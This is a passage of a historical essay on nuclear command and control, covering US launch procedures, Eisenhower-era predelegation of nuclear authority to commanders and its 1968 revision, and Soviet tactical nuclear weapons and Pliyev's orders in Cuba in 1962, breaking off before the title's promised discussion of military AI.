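# Unclear authority over nuclear weapons in crises, and what it implies for human control of military AI

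## What it means to control a nuclear weapon

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, rules, devices and communications through which a state manages its nuclear weapons and orders or prevents their use. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and in almost all of them a single head of state appears to hold the right to order a strike, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making Individual Versus Group Process* (NC3 is the American shorthand for nuclear command, control and communications). A government that sees a rival fire during a crisis will therefore tend to conclude that the rival's leader gave the order, though sometimes the leader did not.

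On 27 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American U-2 spy plane spent more than an hour over Cuba photographing Soviet missile sites. General Issa Pliyev, who commanded the Soviet troops on the island, had forbidden them to fire at American aircraft without his direct order. Pliyev was ill and had gone to rest, and his deputies could not reach him. One of them, Stepan Grechko, decided to shoot, telling a fellow general that they would probably both answer for it. Two missiles destroyed the plane and killed its pilot. In the historian Serhii Plokhy's account of the episode in Air & Space Forces Magazine, President Kennedy took the attack for an escalation and asked how it fitted with the message that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had sent the night before. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, replied, "I do not know how to interpret it."

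Khrushchev had not ordered the U-2 shot down. The *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962), which reached him the next day, gave the regiment's number and its motive, which was to keep the photographs out of American hands, but did not name the officer who had made the decision. The missiles carried ordinary explosives, but a nuclear shot would also have left Washington asking who had ordered it.

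### Authority, capability and custody

The word "control" covers several things that different people may have. Authority is permission under a state's rules to order the use of a weapon. Capability is the physical and technical means to fire it, with or without that permission. Custody is physical possession of the weapon or its warhead. Grechko's air-defence troops had custody of their missiles and the capability to fire them, but the man with the authority to order their use was asleep elsewhere.

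| Weapon | Authority | Capability | Custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| US land-based missile whose ground control centres an attack has destroyed | The president | The crew of a command aircraft, once the launch message arrives | The Air Force unit that guards the silo |
| US submarine missile before 1997, with the submarine out of contact | The president | The submarine's crew | The submarine's crew |
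| Front-line weapon with a coded lock | The head of government | Nobody, until the code-holder and the unit act together | The front-line unit |

The American examples come from *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a study of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists. The submarine example is the most likely to mislead outsiders. Until the Pentagon finished fitting a coded control device to its submarine missiles in 1997, a crew that had lost contact with the national command could still physically launch. A foreign government that knew only that the president alone had the authority to order a launch could have wrongly assumed that crews were unable to launch without a presidential order.

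### From warning to launch

Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, quote an official definition of nuclear command and control that centres on the president's "exercise of authority and direction". The armed services built the NC3 system piece by piece over decades, and an order has to pass through many of its more than 250 components.

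Satellites with infrared sensors provide the first warning of an attack. They detect the heat of a missile's engines almost at once and send the data to command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. Ground radars can confirm the track about ten minutes after launch. The official term for this double check, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), is "dual phenomenology", which means using two independent sources that rely on different physical principles. The check reduces the risk of a false alarm but doesn't eliminate it, and the president may not have time to wait for it. A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine close to the coast takes perhaps half that. A separate Congressional Research Service paper cites analysts who estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide,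 so a president could decide before the radar data arrives.

Next, the officers on duty have to reach the leader. They normally consult their superiors in order of rank and add the president to the call last, but if the attack looked massive they would probably bring the president in immediately. The president hears an assessment, looks through a book of prepared strike options and may choose one, ask for another or do nothing. Nobody else has to agree. This step fails if the leader is dead or out of contact, and people without authority can also interfere. In 1974 the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, was so worried about Richard Nixon's behaviour that he told military officials to seek approval from him or the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, if Nixon ordered a launch. As Knight-Boyle points out, nobody in the chain of command would have been obliged to obey Schlesinger. But an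 observer in Moscow could hardly have known which instruction the officers would follow, and the officers may not have known either.

The president then authenticates the order by reading out a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit", which the command centre uses to confirm who is speaking. The code does not unlock any weapon, though many people believe it does. Cards sometimes go missing. After the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in them, and the FBI later recovered it from the rubbish. The check establishes only the caller's identity, not whether the caller has understood the warning correctly.

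The Pentagon's command centre then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove its origin and codes that unlock the missiles. Transmission could take a minute. An attack might destroy the centre or cut its links, so the United States keeps backups, including a headquarters in Nebraska and two kinds of command aircraft. These make it harder for an enemy to block the president's orders, but each is also another place from which a valid order can come and which the state has to guard against misuse.

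When a launch order arrives, crews open safes and compare the codes in the message with codes on sealed cards. Five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and a launch needs the "votes" of only two crews. Six of the ten officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch. On a submarine, four people reportedly have to take part. Land-based missiles could fire two minutes after the order arrives and submarine missiles after about fifteen, and nobody can recall either kind. This arrangement protects well against a lone officer who wants to fire and against a few who refuse, but it offers little protection against a bad order that is properly authenticated, because the crews cannot know why the president gave it.

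A president can also start the process without any warning of attack, in which case the steps are the same but there is no deadline. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that the officers who received such a call would ask questions, bring in others and refuse an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service, however, expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

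### The always/never dilemma

All of these steps have to work in the middle of an attack, and none of them may happen by mistake. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the conflict between these demands the always/never dilemma, because weapons should always fire when the leader orders it and never otherwise. Specialists call the "always" half positive control and the "never" half negative control. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* connects these terms to Feaver's dilemma.

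A state that fears decapitation, an attack meant to kill its leaders or cut them off from their forces, can keep its weapons assembled and close to the troops who would fire them. But this leaves fewer barriers against someone mishandling a weapon or a frightened officer launching one. If those risks worry the state more, it can store warheads and missiles apart, though this gives an enemy more time to strike before the state can assemble them. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter recognized this problem in the 1950s. Narang and Sagan (2022), in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, quote his admission that the alertness and dispersal he recommended against surprise attack "increases the risk of an irrational or unintended act of war".

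States have three main ways to ease the dilemma, and each moves a different part of control. Predelegation moves authority, because the leader gives subordinates permission in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. American instructions from 1959, for example, allowed certain commanders to use them in a major attack if there was no time or means to contact the president. An enemy then gains less by killing the leader, but a commander has to judge whether the conditions are met, probably with poor information.

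Devolution passes the leader's authority to a successor when the leader is dead or unreachable, so only one person holds it at a time. The successor has to survive, learn of the succession and convince the command centre that they are now in charge. Meanwhile, the enemy may not know whom to approach about a ceasefire.

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code held elsewhere. Arceneaux's *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* describes this as separating administrative control from physical possession, so a leader can send weapons to the front and still withhold the means to use them. The lock's value depends on who has the code. If procedures allow local commanders to disable the lock themselves, it protects against theft but doesn't prevent them from using the weapons without the leader's approval.

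### Three patterns of control

Feaver originally distinguished assertive systems, in which political leaders keep hold of the weapons, from delegative systems, in which they leave them to commanders. Arceneaux objects that soldiers have to deliver the weapons, so every state that means to use them must at some point give soldiers the ability to do so. The difference between states is when they do this, so his revised scheme adds a conditional type between the other two.

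| | Assertive | Conditional | Delegative |
|---|---|---|---|
| When commanders gain capability | Late in a crisis | Early in a crisis | Already in peacetime |
| Administrative features | Leadership keeps the ability to fire | Leadership keeps it in peacetime, commanders receive it in a crisis | Commanders have it at all times |
| Physical features | Warheads and missiles apart and dispersed | Components separate but close together | Weapons assembled |
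| Technical features | Extensive PALs or equivalents | Locks, if any, that commanders can bypass | Few locks or none |
| Main danger | Decapitation | Unintended escalation | Accidental or unauthorised use |

France used delegative control in the Cold War, when it gave its First Army the means to fire tactical nuclear weapons so that the Soviet Union could not count on winning even a limited war. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, classifies present-day China's control as assertive and judges that pattern the least dangerous in a crisis, though it makes retaliation less certain. The conditional pattern is the hardest for outsiders to interpret, because who can fire the weapons changes just as tension rises, and the visible preparations may look like the start of an attack.

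The columns are ideal types that Arceneaux devised for the smaller nuclear powers. The American land-based force combines features of two of them. Its missiles stand ready in their silos, as under delegative control, but the crews need codes from higher command, as under assertive control. An outside government may be able to watch warheads leave a storage site, but it will find it much harder to learn who has the codes or what a commander's standing orders allow.

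### Kinds of use and kinds of doubt

Use is deliberate when someone with authority intentionally orders it. Accidental use is a launch or detonation that nobody intended, caused by mishandling or faulty design. Unauthorised use occurs when someone who has the capability but not the authority fires a weapon. Arceneaux considers two ways this could happen: an officer may set out to evade the chain of command, or may fire without asking because enemy troops are about to overrun the position.

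In inadvertent escalation, by contrast, every act may be deliberate. For example, one side might mount warheads on its missiles as a precaution, and the other might mistake this for preparation to strike and attack first. Both governments ordered their own actions, but neither wanted the war that followed. Predelegated use is hard to classify for a related reason, because it is authorised by the permission the commander already has, even if the leader would have refused at the time.

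Grechko's decision was unauthorised, though the orders on when to fire had been changing. On the evening of 26 October, Pliyev had told Moscow that his forces would use all their anti-aircraft weapons if American aircraft struck Soviet sites. By eight the next morning, he had restricted them to firing only under direct attack. A lone reconnaissance plane met neither condition, but the officers who watched it on radar had been awake all night expecting an invasion.

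Doubt about who may fire a weapon is easy to confuse with doubt about whether it is nuclear. *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020) examines the second kind of doubt. It distinguishes false positives, in which a state mistakes a conventional weapon for a nuclear one, from false negatives, in which a state mistakes a nuclear weapon for a conventional one. In 2017 the United States flew B-1B bombers near North Korea as a conventional show of force. The aircraft had lost their nuclear mission in 1994, yet North Korea described one exercise as a "nuclear bomb dropping drill". If North Korea believed its own statement, it was wrong about the payload, but it had no reason to doubt that the pilots were acting for Washington.

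Kennedy's advisers were in the opposite position during the Cuban missile crisis. They knew that a surface-to-air missile had hit the U-2, and they took this as evidence that a Soviet crew had fired it. They could not tell whether Khrushchev had ordered the attack, and Khrushchev learned only afterwards that his own officers would fire against orders. We are concerned here with this second kind of danger, in which a state is wrong about who controls the other side's weapons or its own.

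## Advance authority given to American commanders, 1953–1968

During the Cold War most Americans believed that only their president could order the use of nuclear weapons. Harry Truman's actions supported this belief. After the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki he barred any further atomic bombing without his express authority, and in 1948 he refused to hand the weapons over to the Pentagon (Burr, 2025). Dwight Eisenhower also supported presidential control, but from 1956 he approved a series of secret papers that let senior officers use nuclear weapons in an emergency without asking him first. John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson kept these permissions in force, and almost no documents about them became public until 1998.

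### From air defence to a general authorisation

In the mid-1950s the United States had almost no early warning of an attack and no efficient way to get an order from the president to the forces. According to Knight-Boyle, Eisenhower turned to predelegation because of these gaps. Eisenhower also transferred most nuclear weapons from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the Department of Defense, which gave officers custody of weapons they had no permission to use. At a National Security Council meeting in February 1956, he asked whether a field commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack would not use every weapon at hand. A month later he added a sentence to the country's basic security policy that allowed the president to authorise the use of nuclear weapons in advance.

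American commanders first received advance authority to use nuclear weapons for air defence. The Killian panel, a group of government advisers, had recommended making nuclear warheads the main weapon against bombers, with "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads", according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that obtained the release of many of the relevant papers. The panel thought small warheads exploding at high altitude would do little harm. In April 1956 Eisenhower approved such authority for responding to air attacks on the United States, its territories and its coastal air-defence zones.

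By early 1957, officials were drafting a much wider advance authority. Wellerstein (2020) describes a February draft in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* that ruled out nuclear weapons against minor attacks, limited their size and number to what was necessary, and required the commander to report any use to the president at once. At the State Department, Smith and Bowie advised Secretary John Foster Dulles in *Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1957) to accept advance authority for the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, in case a nuclear attack cut off contact with the president.

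Eisenhower approved the wider authorisation a week later, on 22 May 1957. James Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary, listed its terms in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. Besides air defence, the authorisation covered responses to attacks on the United States from the sea, attacks by Soviet or Chinese forces on American troops and ships abroad, and a nuclear attack on the continental United States. The new parts could not take effect until the Pentagon had written instructions for the commanders and the State Department and Eisenhower had agreed to them. This took until late 1959.

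Dulles worried that the instructions would leak to allied governments, which might then restrict the use of nuclear weapons from their soil or expel the American forces. The drafters addressed this concern by making any use of the weapons from or on an ally's territory subject to existing agreements with that ally. To reduce the risk of a leak, Eisenhower let only six or seven top commanders read the text and had them certify that they had shown it to nobody (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*).

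Lay noticed that the August 1958 draft defined an attack as a major assault that posed an "immediate and vital military threat", yet gave as one example a single submarine trying to enter a large American port submerged. The draft also allowed a commander to assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese. Lay asked whether, during a war in the Middle East, it might belong to a country there. He also noted that a commander defending his forces could strike every element of the attacking force, including those on Soviet or Chinese territory. When the other side had long-range weapons, such a "defence" could amount to a strike on the Soviet homeland.

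Eisenhower had doubts of his own, which his son John recorded on 19 December 1958 in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President, and Department of State*. The president asked whether a commander would decide, after an enemy submarine fired two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force. He recalled the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, and said he did not want that sort of incident turned into a major attack. His national security adviser, Gordon Gray, confirmed that the instructions also applied to non-nuclear attacks that threatened to destroy American forces overseas. Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, explained that commanders could pursue an attacker into any territory, but into the Soviet Union only if the United States itself had come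 under attack. Eisenhower kept the paper to study it further.

### The instructions of late 1959

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, eventually addressed separate instructions to the commanders of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in the Atlantic and Europe. The version in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* is still missing whole pages, but the main conditions can be read. Even when a commander had no time or means to contact the president or a successor, he had to make sure that nobody assumed the authority to use nuclear weapons "through accident or misinformation". The authority lasted only until he could reach the president again, and the Joint Chiefs limited nuclear use to "circumstances of grave necessity".

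According to the National Security Archive (2001), the advance authority covered an attack on American forces abroad only if it was directed at "major" forces with the evident aim of making them militarily useless. After a nuclear attack on the United States, the defense secretary or the top commanders could order retaliation if they could not reach the president or his successors. Retaliation had to be against the enemy responsible, and the commander needed confirmation, through a procedure the president had approved, that a nuclear attack had taken place.

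The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required a commander in the middle of an ocean to identify every possible means of communication in advance and then try them all. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only if he had established that communication was impossible. This rule stopped him from acting as soon as one line failed, but it also treated prolonged silence as evidence of a nuclear attack, when a technical failure could have caused it. The censors removed the text around this passage, so there may have been further tests. The commander also had to tell his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

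Eisenhower trusted his top commanders to keep to these limits and worried more about the wording. In November 1959 he wrote to Thomas Gates, who would soon become defense secretary, that he did not want the text to amount to "giving license". He asked Gates to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the instructions the same way.

### Delegation further down the chain

An attack could kill the commanders or cut them off, just as it could the president, which was a reason to pass authority further down. In June 1958 Eisenhower objected that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". His 1957 authorisation had allowed permission to extend to the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower. By December 1958 he wanted to approve any extension to those commanders himself. The National Security Archive gives the example of the commander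 of the Seventh Army in Europe, who was to have no such authority without the president's specific approval.

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, reported that the Pacific command had gone much further. Around 1960 he was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, and did research for Admiral Harry Felt, the commander of American forces in the Pacific. In an interview that Naked Capitalism (2017) reproduced, Ellsberg said that Felt had delegated his authority to the Seventh Fleet and down to various commanders, who had delegated it again, and that contact with their superiors failed for "part of every day". If Ellsberg was right, officers well below Felt were regularly in one of the situations in which they believed they could use nuclear weapons.

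Ellsberg's most specific example appeared in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977) reported that he had met a major at Kunsan, South Korea, who in 1960 had 12 aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and who felt that he could order them to their targets in Russia and China. Ellsberg also told Schechtman (2017), in *Daniel Ellsberg on Nuclear War*, that wherever he looked he had found ways for one person to act alone despite the rule that two people must take part in any nuclear decision.

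The documents support only part of this account. They prove that Eisenhower gave advance authority to theatre commanders and that he feared its spread. The late-1959 instructions released in 1998 went to three commands, not including the Pacific, but Pentagon papers from 1968 list the Pacific commander among those with this authority. Felt's delegation to the Seventh Fleet might have been within the 1957 limit on how far down authority could pass, since the Seventh was a numbered fleet, but it would have broken Eisenhower's later rule if nobody had asked him. The evidence for any delegation below the fleet, and for the daily loss of contact, is Ellsberg's word. The major's case is evidence that he believed he had the authority, but does not prove that he did. In a crisis, though, an officer with armed aircraft who wrongly believed he had authority would be as dangerous as one who had it.

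Ellsberg said he had seen a written authorisation for the Pacific commander in Eisenhower's handwriting. He could not produce it or most of his other nuclear papers, because his brother had buried them in a rubbish dump and a tropical storm had scattered its contents. His book *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) relies heavily on notes he made in the 1970s. Wellerstein, a historian who interviewed him at length, argued on the blog Restricted Data that Ellsberg had an exceptional memory and honestly reported what he had experienced. He added that Ellsberg's memories could still be wrong, and that historians should look for corroboration, especially for the most controversial claims.

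Ellsberg told Democracy Now! that he briefed McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, on the delegations in Bundy's first month in office, and that Bundy found them shocking. On 30 January 1961, Bundy warned Kennedy in writing that a "subordinate commander" facing a large Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. The timing fits Ellsberg's story, but Bundy may have meant only the top commanders, whose authority was already on record in the White House. One of Eisenhower's aides had shown Kennedy a booklet with information on the instructions before the inauguration.

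### Kennedy, Johnson and the election of 1964

Kennedy left the instructions as they were. According to Ellsberg, the new president did not want to appear to overrule Eisenhower, the great wartime commander. The permissions were therefore in force during the Berlin crisis of 1961–1962 and the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Soviet defence ministry had drafted a similar order for Cuba in September 1962.

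Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, turned against predelegation soon after the Cuban crisis. In January 1963 he told other officials that it was "not in the US interest", because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He thought only the president should decide how to respond to an apparent nuclear attack. Yet the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) records that in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve an updated version. He may have repeated his objection in the one comment he attached to the recommendation, but censors have removed it. Johnson approved the update on 26 March and understood it to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's version.

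The Joint Chiefs had briefed him earlier that month, and a military aide, Chester Clifton, took notes on who would be in charge if the commanders could not find the president. The vice president came first, but the office had been vacant since Kennedy's death. In that case, Clifton wrote, the power was in McNamara's hands. By law, however, the Speaker of the House was next in line. A commander looking for someone "empowered to act" for a dead president could have had two candidates, the Speaker under the law of succession and McNamara under the military's own arrangements.

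Bundy's summary of 23 September 1964, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, is the fullest short account of what Johnson had approved. It covers four emergencies.

| Emergency | Duty to contact the president | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US from air or space | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
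| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack that has struck the US | Every effort | The Soviet Union, in a strategic attack |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

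Bundy attributed the looser rule for the first two cases to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons was far less serious when they would hit only military forces. The last case was the most likely to develop gradually. A commander in Germany who was losing a conventional battle could decide that he would lose his army if he spent another hour trying to reach Washington, and could then start a nuclear war in Europe without an order.

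Bundy wrote this summary because predelegation had become an election issue. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate and an Air Force reserve general, wanted commanders in Europe to be able to use tactical nuclear weapons on their own authority. Johnson replied in a speech in Seattle on 16 September that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Six days later Bundy told him that this position was inaccurate and left him open "to the charge of deception". He advised Johnson to acknowledge that presidential instructions already existed for very specialised contingencies. Johnson never corrected his statement. Goldwater may have wanted looser conditions than the existing ones, but voters could not compare the two because they did not know about the existing delegation. A Soviet official who believed Johnson would have thought that American forces could not lawfully use nuclear weapons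 once the president was dead and no successor could be found.

### "Furtherance"

By March 1964 the instructions had a code name, "Furtherance". Their most dangerous feature was that, if the president had died or could not be found, commanders were to answer an attack with a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. This came to light when historians obtained the *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968), which records Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, reminding Johnson of the standing instructions in the Cabinet Room on 14 October 1968.

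According to *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012), the full nuclear response applied even if the first attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever of the two countries was responsible. Clifford recommended letting commanders make a limited response against the country that had attacked, which mattered most if the attack was small or accidental. They were to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, called the change essential and said of the old arrangement, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the revision the next day.

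The older documents do not quite match Clifford's description. The 1959 text limited retaliation to the enemy responsible, and Bundy's summary mentions only the Soviet Union as a target. Burr's account of the war plans suggests how China could still have been attacked. The first joint plan, completed in 1960, sent every weapon against the whole communist bloc at once. A later version let the president spare individual countries, but the 1964 instructions apparently contained no explicit order to spare China, so a commander who activated the war plan might have struck China by default.

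It is less certain that a purely conventional attack would have triggered the full response against both countries. Bundy's summary allowed a nuclear reply to an assault on American forces abroad but ruled out strikes on the Soviet Union. Clifford said a nuclear response to conventional attack was "now in the plan", but Burr cannot tell which plan Clifford meant.

Suppose that in 1967 the head of Strategic Air Command, in Nebraska, receives reports of a nuclear explosion on American soil and cannot reach Washington. He must first confirm through the approved procedure that a nuclear attack has taken place, then try to reach the president, the president's successor and the defense secretary. If he reaches none of them, he may order retaliation. The instructions as Clifford described them provide only for the full response, even if the commander suspects that a single Soviet missile was launched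 by mistake or that China had nothing to do with it. He must keep trying to reach a civilian superior, and his authority ends when he succeeds, but by then he can recall only the bombers he has sent and not any missiles he has launched.

After the revision he would presumably have begun with the same checks. He would then have had to identify the attacker, judge whether the attack was large, small or accidental, and choose a response to match. He could no longer have responded with nuclear weapons if the attack was conventional. The change removed the risk that one stray missile would automatically lead to the destruction of two countries. But it required more judgement from an officer who, by definition, had lost contact with the people best placed to tell him what was happening. The released papers contain no explanation of how large a "limited response" could be.

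The Pentagon briefed the commanders on 4 November 1968. For the air-defence, Strategic Air, Pacific and European commands, the new papers also set out how a commander's "personal authority" would pass to someone else if he was unavailable. Washington's written rules therefore allowed authority to pass below the named commanders, whereas Ellsberg had described officers in the Pacific passing it down on their own.

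### Why delegate at all

The best argument for predelegation is that without it, a single bomb on Washington might have prevented any American retaliation. Ellsberg, who warned about the delegations for decades, agreed that authority has to extend to officials outside Washington, "or there would be no real basis for nuclear deterrence", as quoted in a review by the Arms Control Association. Written instructions could also restrain a commander who was cut off with usable weapons, at a time when few or no weapons had coded locks. One such restraint was the ban on striking Soviet territory after an attack on American forces abroad, which was meant to keep a clash over Berlin from automatically becoming a general war.

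Secrecy weakened the argument that advance authority would deter an attack. The instructions would have made retaliation possible even if a strike on Washington killed the president, but an enemy who did not know this had less reason to fear retaliation. In 1964 Johnson publicly denied the arrangement. Soviet planners may have assumed that something like it existed, but the American government gave them no official reason to.

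The main objection to predelegation was McNamara's concern that an officer might misread the situation. A major attack was hard to define in advance, as Eisenhower's example of a torpedoed carrier shows, and under the Atlantic instructions lost communications could count as part of the evidence for one. Limits on targets might also have failed to keep a nuclear war on the battlefield, because the National Security Archive points out that Soviet leaders publicly rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war.

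As warning and communications improved, presidents had less need to give permission in advance, because they were more likely to learn of an attack and send an order in time. General Kehler told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". The air-defence permission, which carried the least risk to civilians, seems to have lasted longest. Until 1992 the commander of the joint American and Canadian air defences could use low-yield nuclear weapons over the two countries, but only under severe restrictions and after repeated attempts to reach the civilian leadership.

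Knight-Boyle concludes that predelegation ended entirely, and no public document contradicts this, but the evidence is incomplete. In 2001 the Pentagon apparently opposed releasing parts of Eisenhower's instructions because they related to war plans still in effect, and in 2012 Burr wrote that whether predelegation survived in some form was not a matter of public record. Ellsberg said in 2017 that a great deal of delegation "undoubtedly" continued, but admitted that he had no direct knowledge of it. The Pentagon's 2024 report on nuclear strategy reaffirmed that the president "remains the sole authority to direct U.S. nuclear employment". This does not by itself rule out predelegation, since a commander acting on advance permission would also be using the president's authority.

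## Soviet tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, October 1962

American predelegation was secret, but Soviet leaders knew that American forces abroad had nuclear weapons. In October 1962 American leaders did not know that the Soviet troops in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons, short-range arms meant for the battlefield. They found out in January 1992, when General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the Soviet deployment, mentioned the weapons at a conference in Havana. Historians have since worked out which weapons were on the island, but they still disagree about whether General Pliyev, the Soviet commander, ever had permission to use them.

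### The weapons and the invasion plan

The main Soviet weapons were R-12 and R-14 missiles, which could reach much of the United States. The original plan of May 1962 also included 80 nuclear warheads for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles. In September Khrushchev added 12 warheads for Luna rockets and six nuclear bombs for IL-28 aircraft, but he turned down 18 more short-range missiles proposed by his defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky. The cruise missiles and Lunas were useful mainly against an invasion force or the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay.

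The National Security Archive (2013) reconstructed the deployment from Soviet military papers and compared it with American intelligence from the time.

| Weapon | Nuclear warheads in Cuba | What American planners believed |
|---|---|---|
| R-12 missile | 36 | They assumed that the warheads were there but never found them |
| FKR-1 cruise missile | 80 | They took it for the Sopka, a coastal-defence missile with a conventional warhead |
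| Luna rocket | 12 | They had photographs of it by 25 October but discounted a nuclear warhead |
| IL-28 bomber | 6 bombs | They called the aircraft an offensive weapon but did not detect the bombs |

Four submarines, including B-59, carried one nuclear torpedo each. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of the scholarship, Morgan (2023) also counts six nuclear warheads for the Sopka missile. If Morgan is right, the Americans underestimated even the Sopka, which they thought they had identified.

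In an essay in Arms Control Today's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002), McNamara instead recalled that on 27 October the CIA still thought the first R-12 warheads were at sea, a few days from Cuba. That estimate gave Kennedy's advisers a reason to attack before the warheads arrived, but the warheads had been on the island since 4 October.

*The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Norris 2012), a tally of both sides' nuclear forces, records that one ship landed 90 warheads that day and another brought 68 more on 23 October. Twenty-four of the 68 were for R-14 missiles that never reached Cuba, and these warheads stayed aboard. The other 44 were presumably for cruise missiles. Soviet troops unloaded these tactical warheads on the nights of 26, 27 and 28 October, although ships with more long-range missiles had already turned back. More than half of the cruise-missile warheads may therefore have come ashore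 during the worst days of the crisis.

Meanwhile the American armed forces were preparing to attack. On the afternoon of 27 October the Joint Chiefs recommended an air strike two days later and an invasion a week after that. The air force planned 1,080 sorties for the first day. *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (Glaeser, 2025), a sociologist's study of how both leaders lost control of their forces, puts the planned invasion force at more than 90,000 soldiers. The Pentagon estimated 18,500 American casualties. It expected "heavy losses" if the defenders used nuclear weapons, but did not think nuclear use likely. American photo interpreters never located the bunkers that held the warheads, so bombers could have destroyed the warheads only by luck.

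McNamara later asked how the tactical weapons were supposed to prevent an invasion when the Americans knew nothing about them. Eisenhower's secret instructions were a weak deterrent for the same reason.

### Pliyev's orders

As far as the National Security Archive can tell, commanders in Cuba could not have fired the long-range missiles without codes from Moscow. The tactical weapons had no technical lock, but they were not ready to fire because Colonel Nikolai Beloborodov's special troops stored the warheads apart from the missile units. Beloborodov said in 1992 that the missile officers would have needed an order from the General Staff, and that his own men would have needed separate codes before they could hand over a warhead. These codes were instructions to people and did not unlock the weapons, so no device would have stopped his men and a missile unit if they had decided to act together.

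The first document about Pliyev's authority is a draft order of 8 September 1962. It would have let him decide to use tactical nuclear weapons if the Americans attacked Cuba and he could not reach Moscow. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, adds the condition that all other means of defence had proved insufficient. Malinovsky never signed the draft. It shows that the defence ministry was considering predelegation on terms much like the American ones, but not that Pliyev received this authority. The National Security Archive suspects that Malinovsky wanted to grant it but Khrushchev did not approve.

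Gribkov said in 1992 that Malinovsky had given commanders the same permission orally before they left for Cuba, and other Soviet veterans later agreed. This is possible, but the veterans were recalling conversations from thirty years earlier. It is also unclear why Malinovsky would have left the written version unsigned in September if he did give permission orally.

The Presidium, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling body, met on 22 October to discuss a possible American landing, before Kennedy announced the discovery of the missiles on television. Svetlana Savranskaya, a historian at the National Security Archive, quotes an aide's notes of the meeting in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project. According to the notes, Khrushchev wanted Pliyev to make every effort not to use atomic weapons at first. If the Americans landed, Pliyev could use the tactical weapons, but he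 would need instructions to use the long-range missiles.

The cable Malinovsky sent that night was stricter. He told Pliyev to repel an attack with all Soviet and Cuban forces, "excluding" the long-range missiles and "all Beloborodov's cargo", which meant every nuclear warhead on the island. Together, the notes and the cable show that Khrushchev had considered a nuclear defence of Cuba but did not order one. Malinovsky did not mention any earlier permission, so the cable does not show whether one existed. Norris writes that Khrushchev rescinded a predelegation order after Kennedy's speech, but the only known written order is the unsigned draft.

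Kramer counts a cable of 25 October, sent after Pliyev had asked for clarification, as a second categorical ban, citing an article in the Russian army's newspaper. In the cable of that date that Savranskaya prints, Malinovsky told Pliyev to leave the R-14 warheads aboard their ship, prepare the ship for the voyage home and have the captain sink it in an emergency. This cable does not mention the use of weapons on the island, so the second ban has weaker support than the first.

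On 26 October Pliyev sent Moscow a request whose text is unknown. Kramer reconstructs it from the reply and the memories of former officials. Pliyev apparently reported that Castro wanted him to prepare for a nuclear strike, and that he had decided to move warheads closer to the missiles. He asked Moscow to approve the move and to let him order the tactical missiles prepared for launch if American troops invaded.

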